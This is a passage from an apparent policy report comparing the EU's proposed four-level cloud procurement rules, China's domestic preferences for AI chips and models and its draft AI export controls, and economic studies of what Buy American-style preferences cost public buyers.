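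American companies have tried to address these fears. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own local management. The European Commission argues that such special versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues". It is right about legal power, because the parent company can still receive an order, but less fair about practical risk, because local staff with separate systems can make an order slower and harder to carry out.

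### The four levels

Each member state would have to assess its risks within a year of the Act's entry into force, and again every two years. It would list the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve "public order", in fields such as energy, health, policing, border control and defence. For each activity it would choose level 2, 3 or 4, after considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm unlawful foreign access or an outage could do. Activities not on the list would need level 1.

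| Level | How a supplier qualifies | Suppliers under foreign control | Where buyers need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assesses itself | Can qualify | Ordinary public services |
| 2 | Passes an independent audit | No exclusion by country in the articles | Public-order activities with lower risk |
| 3 | Passes an independent audit | Only from countries the Commission approves | Public-order activities with higher risk |
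| 4 | Passes an independent audit | No route through country approval | The most critical activities, including defence |

The levels are cumulative, so a service that fails any level 2 requirement cannot reach level 3. The detailed criteria are in an annex, which the Commission would have to review at least every 18 months and could amend unless the Parliament or the Council objected within two months. A supplier that qualified one year might therefore face stricter criteria the next, without a new law.

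The proposal borrows its definition of control from an EU defence-funding law, which defines it as the power to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. By this definition, an Irish subsidiary of an American group is under American control. This is stricter than the American June draft, which had incorporation in the United States as one of its criteria. A minority American shareholder would not necessarily put a French company under American control.

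The Commission accepts that keeping data in Europe solves only part of the problem. Under the proposal, member states also should not confine data to their own territory without good reason. France, for example, should not require French servers when Belgian ones would meet the same need.

The law of the supplier's home country matters most at level 3. The Commission could admit suppliers from a foreign country only if that country:

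- has a decision from the Commission that it protects personal data adequately;
- has no power over suppliers that would conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data;
- cannot force a supplier to degrade or stop a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept;
- does not impede the supply of up-to-date technology;
- keeps its market open to EU cloud services;
- gives EU suppliers equal access to its own public purchasing of cloud services.

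The United States would probably not meet the conditions. Its personal-data decision covers only companies that have joined a particular scheme, the CLOUD Act is hard to reconcile with the second condition, and American sanctions law is close to what the third condition describes. The US government also restricts exports of advanced chips and tells its agencies to prefer American AI. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, with which the Commission discussed its plans, are more likely to qualify, although Britain also has sanctions and surveillance laws. The third condition could exclude almost any country with an independent foreign policy if the Commission read it strictly.

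European ownership does not fully protect data from foreign courts either. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that the French company OVHcloud held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario court upheld the order in 2025, partly because OVHcloud does business in Canada. Any European supplier that does well abroad is exposed to foreign courts in a similar way.

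### How much buying the strict levels would cover

The proposal does not set the share of purchases that would need level 3 or 4. It says most public services would not need the highest levels, but it leaves the choice to the member states. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* criticises the proposal for not defining "sovereignty". The lack of a definition of "public order" may matter more, because the scope of levels 2 to 4 depends on that term. One country could require level 3 for every hospital, while another could require it only for a register of organ donors. The Commission would review these choices and could impose a different level.

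In exceptional cases, buyers could also choose not to apply the levels. They could do this if no recognised service met the need and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The proposal sets no threshold for disproportionate cost, so a buyer facing a price 30 per cent higher would have to guess whether it qualified.

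Buyers might use these exceptions heavily at first. Member states would have until the day the Act begins to apply to name the authorities that recognise suppliers. An authority would then have 60 days to assess an application, and other member states would have 60 more to object. Unless the authorities started early, large suppliers could not complete the process until about four months after the rules began to bind buyers. Small companies would have an advantage at level 1, because their own declarations would count across the EU without an authority's approval.

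If a risk assessment showed that an activity needed a different cloud service, the public body would have at most 12 months to move. The Defense Department's seven months to replace Claude suggest that 12 months is feasible for replacing one model. Moving a tax authority's database, with twenty years of software built around it, would be much harder.

### Points for European value

In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to score each bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. A bidder could earn points by using European software, research, models or hardware, so the model's origin could count, unlike in the four levels.

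A recital suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. That sounds small, but its effect on price can be large. Suppose that price is worth 45 of the 120 points, and that each bid receives

45 × (lowest price / its own price).

An American bid of €1 million gets all 45 points for price, while a European bid of equal quality at €1.4 million gets 32.1. If the European bidder gets all 15 points for European value and the American gets none, the European wins by 47.1 to 45. The European bidder could charge almost 50 per cent more than the American and still win.

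The gap would usually be smaller, because an American company may use European researchers and a French one almost certainly uses American chips. A European bidder with 12 points could charge up to about 22 per cent more than a rival with 4, which is close to the 25 per cent that China's price preference allows a domestic bidder.

The binding article requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive" and does not mention the figure of 15 points. The requirement is hard to apply, because the points are useful only if they sometimes change who wins a tender, and in those cases they are decisive. An American bidder that lost despite scoring higher on everything else would have an obvious argument in court.

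The WTO's procurement agreement is another difficulty. The Commission relies on the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public order, which is separate from the narrow one for national security. It has a reasonable case for using this exception to keep police files out of a foreign government's reach, but a much weaker one for using it to justify points whose stated purpose is to develop European industry. The proposal also aims to raise European suppliers' market share by 2035, which an American trade lawyer would surely cite as evidence that public order was not the only motive.

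### The preference for open source

The open-source provision is milder. Member states would have to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking account of security, total cost and other objective criteria. The text does not require anyone to choose an open-source product, although the article's heading includes the phrase "open source first".

The provision has no test of origin, so it could favour a Chinese program over a closed French one. It is unclear how the provision applies to AI models, because the EU definition of an open-source licence requires the publisher to make the source code available, and an open-weight model comes without its training code. A fully open model fits the definition much better. One example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

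The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to five hypothetical purchases, assuming the European hosts meet the detailed criteria for their level.

| System | Level the service could reach | Points for European value | Open-source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model on an American company's cloud in Frankfurt | 1 or 2, probably not 3 | Few | No |
| The same model on a French-owned cloud | Up to 4 | Some, for the host | No |
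| Chinese open-weight model on a German-owned cloud | Up to 4 | Some, for the host | Unclear |
| French open-weight model on a French-owned cloud | Up to 4 | Most | Unclear |
| Chinese open-weight model on an agency's own servers | Not applicable | Few, if there is a tender | Unclear |

The example of an American model on a French-owned cloud resembles a real plan. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced that they planned to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on Microsoft's technology.

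### Suppliers, market share and cost

According to the Commission, EU suppliers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there since, while three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent. The figures match those that Synergy Research Group, an American market-research firm, published in July 2025. Synergy counted rented computing, development platforms and hosted private clouds, so the figures do not measure sales of AI models. It also found that European suppliers had roughly tripled their cloud revenue since 2017. They lost share because the market grew about twice as fast as they did.

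The strict levels alone would change these shares only a little. Suppose, for example, that public bodies account for 15 per cent of cloud spending and put a fifth of that, or 3 per cent of the market, at levels 3 and 4. If European companies already had 15 per cent of this business and then won all of it, their share of the whole market would rise from 15 to about 17.5 per cent. The Commission hopes that private companies in regulated industries will copy the public sector, and the proposal would let the Commission extend some duties to them later.

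The strict levels would change competition considerably, because the three biggest suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, probably could not compete there with services they control themselves. For plain storage and computing, a buyer could still choose among OVHcloud, Scaleway, Deutsche Telekom, IONOS, STACKIT and others, which should be enough for real competition. Specialised databases and ready-made AI tools would attract fewer bidders, because the American companies offer much more in these areas than the European ones.

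Audits might also reduce the number of European bidders. Suppliers would pay for their own audits and submit them for review every year. A hypothetical €200,000 audit would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of €5 million, but a negligible share of a telecoms group's. The audits would burden smaller firms most, although the proposal sets member states a target of giving 25 per cent of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized firms.

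The Commission puts its own budget for the Act at about €34.6 million from 2028 to 2034, with another €54.3 million from fees that public bodies would pay for joint purchasing and shared computing. It expects the joint purchasing fee to be about 2 per cent of what an authority spends. These sums leave out the main cost, which is what public bodies would pay to switch services and any difference in price afterwards. The explanatory memorandum says that savings on computer systems and faster purchasing will make up for the costs to public authorities, without giving totals for either. The Commission's internal review board approved the impact assessment on 8 May 2026 but asked for improvements.

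Outside estimates do not fill the gap. Supporters of European suppliers often cite a 2025 study by the French consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large technology users, which found that European organisations spend about €265 billion a year on American cloud services and software. The figure measures dependence on American suppliers. Customers received services and software for that money, and they would have to pay European suppliers for them too.

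Critics have focused on market access. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. EUDCA (2026), which represents data-centre operators, welcomed the Act as a step towards more computing capacity, and its members would gain from the faster building permits elsewhere in the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that most of those who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU.

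### What earlier European criteria selected

Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020 to connect European cloud suppliers through common standards. It wrote technical rules and created labels, the highest of which requires protection from non-European law, but did not build a cloud of its own. American and Chinese companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba, joined. Scaleway, one of the French founders, left in 2021, complaining that the project had come to serve the companies that already dominated the market.

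No public buyer had to use a Gaia-X label, and European suppliers' market share kept falling until 2022. Gaia-X may have helped companies exchange data, which was one of its aims, but it failed to move purchases to European suppliers. The Commission's proposal differs mainly in making the levels compulsory.

The Commission's own tender is better evidence of what compulsory criteria would do. In October 2025 it invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. It scored bidders on eight aspects of independence from foreign control:

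| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Ownership and strategy | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security | 10% |
| Environment | 5% |

It also set minimum levels. These were important because a supplier that scored nothing on law and full marks on everything else would still average 90 per cent. CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, criticised the weighting because a high average can hide a serious weakness.

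In April 2026 the Commission chose four European bidders. Two were STACKIT, owned by the parent group of the supermarket chain Lidl, and Scaleway, owned by the French telecoms group Iliad. The others were Luxembourg's Post Telecom, with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, and Belgium's Proximus, whose partners include the French AI developer Mistral and S3NS. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software.

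The criteria kept Google out as the operator but allowed its software. This makes sense if the main fear is a court order for the data, because Thales controls access to it. It does less for a buyer who fears that Google might one day have to stop supplying updates. The tender also favoured companies backed by a large group, but it produced four competing suppliers, more than one would expect from a rule that simply protected a national champion.

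### European models and American chips

Mistral is the only EU company with a broad range of large language models near the frontier, though its best models have trailed the strongest American and Chinese ones. This gap matters mainly for harder tasks. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope, shifted in 2024 from building its own large models towards helping customers use AI.

Mistral's capacity could probably cover ordinary office use. Suppose 10 million public employees each send 20 requests a day, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. That makes 200 billion tokens a day, or about 7 million a second over eight working hours. If a server with eight chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, the EU would need about 700 servers, or 5,600 chips. Mistral has announced a data centre near Paris with about 13,800 Nvidia chips. But Mistral also needs chips for training and for private customers, and AI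 agents use far more tokens than answering questions does. If the average use per employee rose fiftyfold, the public sector alone would need about 280,000 chips.

Since the levels do not apply to models, a public body could use an open-weight model from any country on a European cloud, or a closed one whose developer agreed to let a European company host it. The Act would therefore cost buyers less than a rule on the origin of models. Apart from the points for European value, it would also give Mistral less protection than its supporters might expect.

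Like the Korean teams, Mistral depends on Nvidia's chips. European clouds mostly use the same chips, along with Nvidia's software for running models. The proposal would fund research on European processors and reward their use in tenders "to the greatest extent feasible", a realistic qualifier because buyers cannot yet insist on them.

The US government has already shown how it could use this dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, but not to Germany or France. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

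A ban on chip exports would still harm European companies more slowly than an order to close a hosted service. Chips they already own would keep working, so they would feel the ban mainly when they wanted more chips or replacements. Losing access to American cloud software would cause harm faster than a chip ban but more slowly than a closed service. S3NS could keep running its copy of Google's system, but without security updates it would become less secure every month.

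## China's preference for home-made chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and European officials fear that it might cut off their supply. China's government discourages companies from buying some of the foreign chips they could still get, and it keeps foreign AI services away from the Chinese public. These two policies have had very different results, because China is short of good chips but has plenty of good models.

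### The price preference

Since 2003, China's procurement law has required public buyers to choose domestic goods, with some exceptions, but it did not define a domestic product. A notice from the State Council's General Office (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, provides a definition. Under the notice, when domestic and other products compete, the buyer takes 20 per cent off the domestic price before comparing bids. A domestic product priced below 1.25 million yuan can therefore beat a foreign one priced at 1 million.

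The definition has three parts:

1. A company must make the product in China, turning parts or materials into something with a new name and use. Assembly can be enough, but packaging and labelling are not.
2. Components made in China must account for a set share of the cost.
3. For certain products, key components or production steps must also be Chinese.

The Finance Ministry has five years to set the shares and key components for each product, and must then allow a transition of three to five years. Until it does so for a given product, only the first part applies. A server assembled in Xiamen around American chips can therefore count as Chinese, so the preference may do little for Chinese chipmakers at first.

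The preference doesn't depend on the owner's nationality. The notice forbids buyers to discriminate by brand, shareholding or the investors' country, and guidance from the finance and industry ministries (2025) repeats this. An American-owned factory in Suzhou gets the preference, but a Chinese-owned one in Vietnam does not. The European Commission's proposal is based mainly on who controls the supplier, so it would treat the two companies the opposite way.

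Proving origin is also much simpler than under GSA's March draft. The supplier signs a one-page declaration, and the buyer is not allowed to ask for more proof. Officials check the records only after a complaint or during an inspection, which saves paperwork but probably lets some false declarations through.

AI models mostly fall outside the preference. It covers goods but not intangible assets, and the Finance Ministry's 2022 purchasing catalogue lists software as an intangible asset and cloud computing as a service. A supplier can still get the deduction for a model as part of a larger bid. If domestic goods make up at least 80 per cent of the cost of everything the supplier offers, the whole bid gets the deduction. Shanghai's finance bureau (2026) includes services in that total. For example, a bid with 9 million yuan of Chinese servers and 1 million yuan of installation would qualify,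 because the servers are 90 per cent of the total. If the supplier added 3 million yuan of work to fine-tune a model, the share would fall to 69 per cent and the bid would lose the deduction, even if Chinese engineers did all the work.

Shanghai also lets bidders add this deduction to the one for small firms. If the small-firm deduction is 10 per cent, a small domestic bidder could charge almost 43 per cent more than a large foreign rival and still win.

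### Instructions about chips

The pressure to buy domestic chips is stronger, but it is harder to document because officials have given many of the instructions privately. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The concern had some basis, because American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off switches. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

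A stricter order then required new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would review projects further along case by case, according to investingLive (2025). In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, to a list of approved products for state buyers.

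Private companies need permission too. The United States licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20, but Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites that report and describes access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain. No public text sets out which private companies may import what, so a company planning a data centre in December 2026 has to guess which chips it will be allowed to import.

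### Registration of AI services

The main barrier to foreign models is a licensing system that states no preference for Chinese ones. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register. The tests cover political content as well as harms such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies building on someone else's model were to use one that the regulator had already registered.

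The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. The large American chatbots are not available to the public in China. Apple, which uses OpenAI's ChatGPT in its software elsewhere, chose Alibaba as a partner for iPhones in China, according to Alibaba's chairman.

US developers are also partly responsible for this barrier. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control in 2025. The registration rules don't cover AI that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese manufacturer can download Meta's Llama and run it in its own offices. The barrier is therefore high for public services but much lower for open-weight models used internally.

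### What Chinese chips can do

A chip can be good enough to run a model but not to train one. A fault in one chip can interrupt a whole training run, whereas the failure of a server running a finished model affects only some users.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. The people who described the problem blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. It had hoped to release the model in May.

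Other developers have managed to train models on Chinese chips. In a May 2025 paper, Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own chips. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. But Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does, and GLM-Image is a small model.

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and Huawei announced that its systems could run it. In February, an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. If that is right, DeepSeek still depended on American chips to train V4, even though Chinese customers could run it on Chinese ones.

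Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's largest system of early 2025 with Nvidia's. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Speed per chip (petaflops) | 0.8 | 2.5 |
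| Power per petaflop (kilowatts) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Huawei's system had a higher total peak speed, but it needed over three times as many chips and more than twice the power per unit of speed. Peak speed leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data or recovering from faults. The gap in actual training may well have been larger.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chips used 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. After Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent complained about their power bills, several local governments cut power prices by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. At half price, a data centre that uses 40 per cent more electricity pays 70 per cent (0.5 × 1.4) of what an unsubsidised one with Nvidia chips would pay. The local government's subsidy can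 therefore more than cover the extra electricity, but it doesn't make up for delayed models.

### What the chipmakers have gained

Chinese chipmakers have gained many customers. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times the very low figure from a year earlier.

Figures for Nvidia's remaining share conflict. InvestingLive wrote in November 2025 that the share had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, while an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put it at 55 per cent for 2025. The first figure probably covers new sales of advanced chips late that year, and the second the whole year. Even on the second figure, other suppliers' combined share rose from 5 per cent at Nvidia's peak to 45 per cent.

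Quality is improving as well. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), though this was a seller's claim about its own product. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a brokerage report that Chinese developers and chipmakers now design software and hardware together, but that individual Chinese chips still lag Nvidia's. An investment manager quoted in the same article said the market expected that Huawei's monthly capacity for its newest chips could rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Investors have already pushed up share prices on such expectations, but these are not yet evidence of output.

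### Two governments pushing the same way

American export controls, as well as Beijing's policies, push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. The controls also hold back Chinese chipmaking by keeping the most advanced machines out of the country. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, the top Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

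The effect of China's own rules is clearest where Washington allowed a sale and Beijing stopped it, as with the 600,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expected Chinese AI companies to have computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). The H200 has more memory than the older H100 but about the same raw speed, so the blocked chips would have added about 13 per cent to that total.

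The latest American measure could further reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies. They have avoided the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially in South-East Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a foreign data centre has needed a US licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. Existing suppliers have until February to get a licence or stop. IFP had expected rented computing power to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, which would have been almost a third of China's total.

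| Measure | Government | Computing power at stake (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval withheld for H200 imports | China | About 600,000 |
| Licences for rented chips, end of 2026 | United States | About 1 million |
| Licences for rented chips, end of 2027 | United States | About 2.8 million |

The American figures are upper limits, because some suppliers may get licences and smaller rentals remain legal. Still, Chinese developers' recent complaints are mostly about rented chips. Tencent expects its next models to take longer. Z.ai has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, and Moonshot thinks the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad.

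Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, despite American approval for some sales, so new ones would not arrive now even if Beijing welcomed them. Smuggled chips provide another 22 per cent of China's AI computing power, by IFP's estimate, and American officials plan to pursue smugglers harder. China's preference for its own chips puts its companies at a disadvantage while better foreign chips are available, but it prepares them for losing access to those. If the American limits last, the early start on Huawei's chips may look sensible, even though it delayed DeepSeek in 2025.

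### Many developers behind the barrier

Even with protection, China has at least nine companies that train large models: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. The US Defense Department, by comparison, has three suppliers of frontier models left.

These companies have competed hard on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a new model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. Within weeks ByteDance priced its main model at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut one model's price from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two smaller models free. Foreign companies took almost no part in this price war. Chinese developers now put pressure on prices abroad too. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper competition for OpenAI and Anthropic.

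Entering the model market is expensive, but much easier than building an advanced chip factory. A new developer can rent chips, hire engineers from a rival and study published weights and papers. China also has several chip designers, but they depend on very few advanced factories. When SMIC is at full capacity, another good design doesn't increase the total number of chips made. Registration also opens the model market to any Chinese company that passes the tests, whereas a contract with one national champion would favor that company.

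It is hard to say how much the barrier to foreign models helped Chinese developers. ChatGPT might have taken much of the Chinese market if OpenAI and the Chinese and US governments had allowed it, leaving local developers with less revenue. But China has a huge number of customers and engineers, which a smaller country would not gain by copying its registration rules.

The chip shortage could weaken this competition. A strategist at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in data centres at home. Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these companies, which also sell competing models. A cloud provider short of chips would be tempted to serve its own model first. Prices had been falling, but Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 per cent in February 2026, citing strong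 demand. If the smaller developers cannot get chips, the chip rules on both sides may do more to concentrate the Chinese model market than registration has.

### China's draft export controls

Many foreign companies now depend on Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are the strongest available. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to control what these developers send abroad. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to an existing catalogue, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

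荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model would fall into the restricted group if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten in ability. The ranking condition is unusual because a competitor's release could determine whether a developer falls under it.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This makes a large difference for four leading models.

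| Model | Condition it meets | Weights published | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion weights | Yes | Exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion weights | Yes, in its open version | Exempt |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Top ten in ability | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion weights | No | Restricted |

A model that a company has finished but not published is not already public, so its first release could count as an export. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television. The government let these releases go ahead, but registration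 also gives it a point at which it could refuse the next one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

荣 traces part of the policy to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials investigated the sale and ordered the parties to cancel it in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it would stay independent. The draft also covers such cases, because it includes transfers of ownership and changes of corporate control.

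The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke was more wary in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is letting models keep flowing while making clear that it can cut them off. Webster, writing before the draft, noted that President Xi Jinping had called in July both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

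Export controls could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the controls would affect companies such as Cursor, which built on Kimi, only when they needed a new base model.

### Developers that keep their weights

Developers can also stop releasing model weights without a government order. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Baidu had earlier withheld the weights of ERNIE 5.0.

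A commercial motive is enough to explain this. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment between July and September, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. If it publishes the weights of its best model, any cloud company can sell access to it without paying for the training. Publishing wins users and helps a young developer become known, but Alibaba already has plenty of customers. The decision came a month after the draft controls, but that does not show that the controls caused it.

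The draft may nevertheless make closed models less safe for foreign customers. It does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but it restricts putting an unpublished model on servers abroad. If the final version keeps that distinction, a German company that wants Qwen4-Max might have to send its data to China, unless Alibaba gets permission to run the model in Europe. Sending data to China was also what worried DHS most about DeepSeek.

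## What earlier preferences cost buyers: the Buy American Act and Brazil's computer market

Nobody has yet measured what the new AI rules cost buyers, but economists have studied older preferences for domestic goods for decades. The US Buy American Act of 1933 favours domestic products through a price preference, while Brazil kept foreign small computers out of its market until the early 1990s. Both policies were expensive, though a small price preference can sometimes save a government money.

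### How a preference changes the bids

Under a 20 per cent preference, a domestic bid of 115 beats a foreign bid of 100, which the buyer counts as 120. But a foreign firm that knows about the preference and expects a domestic bid of 115 can bid just under 95.8, which counts as just under 115. The foreign firm then wins, and the buyer pays about 4 per cent less than the 100 it would have paid without the preference. The firm can do this only if its costs are low enough, and it has to guess its rival's bid. If it guesses too high and bids 98, the buyer counts that as 117.6 and pays the domestic firm 115.

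In *Government procurement and international trade*, McAfee and McMillan (1989) worked out when the saving outweighs the extra cost. In their model, each firm knows its own cost, but the buyer and the other firms know only how likely different costs are. If foreign firms usually have lower costs, they face little competition from domestic rivals and can bid well above cost. A preference for domestic firms forces them to bid closer to cost.

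To pay as little as possible on average, the buyer should choose the firm with the lowest value of

J(c) = c + G(c)/g(c),

where c is the firm's cost, G(c) is the probability that a firm from its country has a cost of c or less, and g(c) is the corresponding probability density. The second term is the profit the buyer has to leave the firm. If every cost in a country's range is equally likely, this term is simply the firm's cost minus the lowest cost in the range.

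Suppose the lowest possible cost is 100 for foreign firms and 110 for domestic firms. A foreign firm with a cost of 140 has a J of 180, and a domestic firm with a cost of 144 has a J of 178. The buyer should choose the domestic firm, even though its cost is higher. Under these assumptions, a domestic firm should win whenever its cost is less than 5 above the foreign firm's.

McAfee and McMillan also simulated auctions in which foreign costs ranged from 100 to 200 and domestic costs were higher by a set percentage. The table gives the average amount the government paid with two domestic and two foreign bidders. The figure for exclusion at a 25 per cent disadvantage is calculated from the same assumptions.

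| Domestic cost disadvantage | No preference | 10% preference | Best preference | Foreign firms excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146.5 | 147.0 | 146.3 (at 3.8%) | 183.3 |
| 25% | 154.5 | 153.3 | 153.2 (at 8.8%) | 208.3 |
| 50% | 162.8 | 160.8 | 160.4 (at 16.6%) | 250.0 |

The preference that saves the buyer the most is about a third of the cost gap between domestic and foreign firms, and in these examples it saves at most 1.5 per cent. Excluding foreign firms costs the buyer 25 to 55 per cent more than a 10 per cent preference would. A preference lowers prices by pressing the cheaper foreign firms to bid lower, which can't happen when a ban removes them from the auction.

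More domestic bidders reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. With four domestic firms, two foreign ones and a 50 per cent cost gap, the government pays about 157 under a 10 per cent preference and 210 under a ban. (McAfee and McMillan's own comparison shows a wider gap, apparently because it repeats a figure for two domestic and four foreign bidders.)

The argument reverses when domestic firms are cheaper. In one simulation, a 25 per cent preference for domestic firms that already had a 10 per cent cost advantage raised the government's costs by 9.6 per cent. The United States has several of the world's leading AI developers, and a preference for them would put little pressure on anyone to bid lower. A European government has a better case on price, but the points for European value in the European Commission's proposal could amount to a price preference of almost 50 per cent. By the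 one-third rule, that would suit a cost gap of about 150 per cent, if the rule holds for gaps so large.

The model also assumes that the winner cannot subcontract the whole job to a losing bidder, but an AI supplier often could. A domestic reseller might win with the help of a preference and then supply the losing foreign developer's AI model at a markup.

*Government Procurement* modelled a small open economy with many competing suppliers and found that a ban on foreign purchases has no effect on prices if domestic firms already make more than the government needs. The government buys domestic goods, and private customers buy the imports. These assumptions are reasonable for office chairs, but the most capable AI models come from only a few companies.

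### Evidence from real auctions

Road contracts are the best place to test these predictions, because American states publish many of the bids. Rosa (2019), in *Resident Bid Preference, Affiliation, and Procurement Competition*, studied New Mexico's 5 per cent preference for in-state firms. Rosa's model allowed firms' costs to rise and fall together, as they would if several bought asphalt from the same quarry. An earlier version of the study estimated that the preference raised the state's costs by 1.2 per cent.

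A preference can do more damage by discouraging firms from bidding. Preparing a bid costs money, so a large firm may not bother if it expects to lose to a favoured rival. Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011) found in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* that accounting for firms' decisions about whether to bid significantly changed their assessment of California's preference for small businesses.

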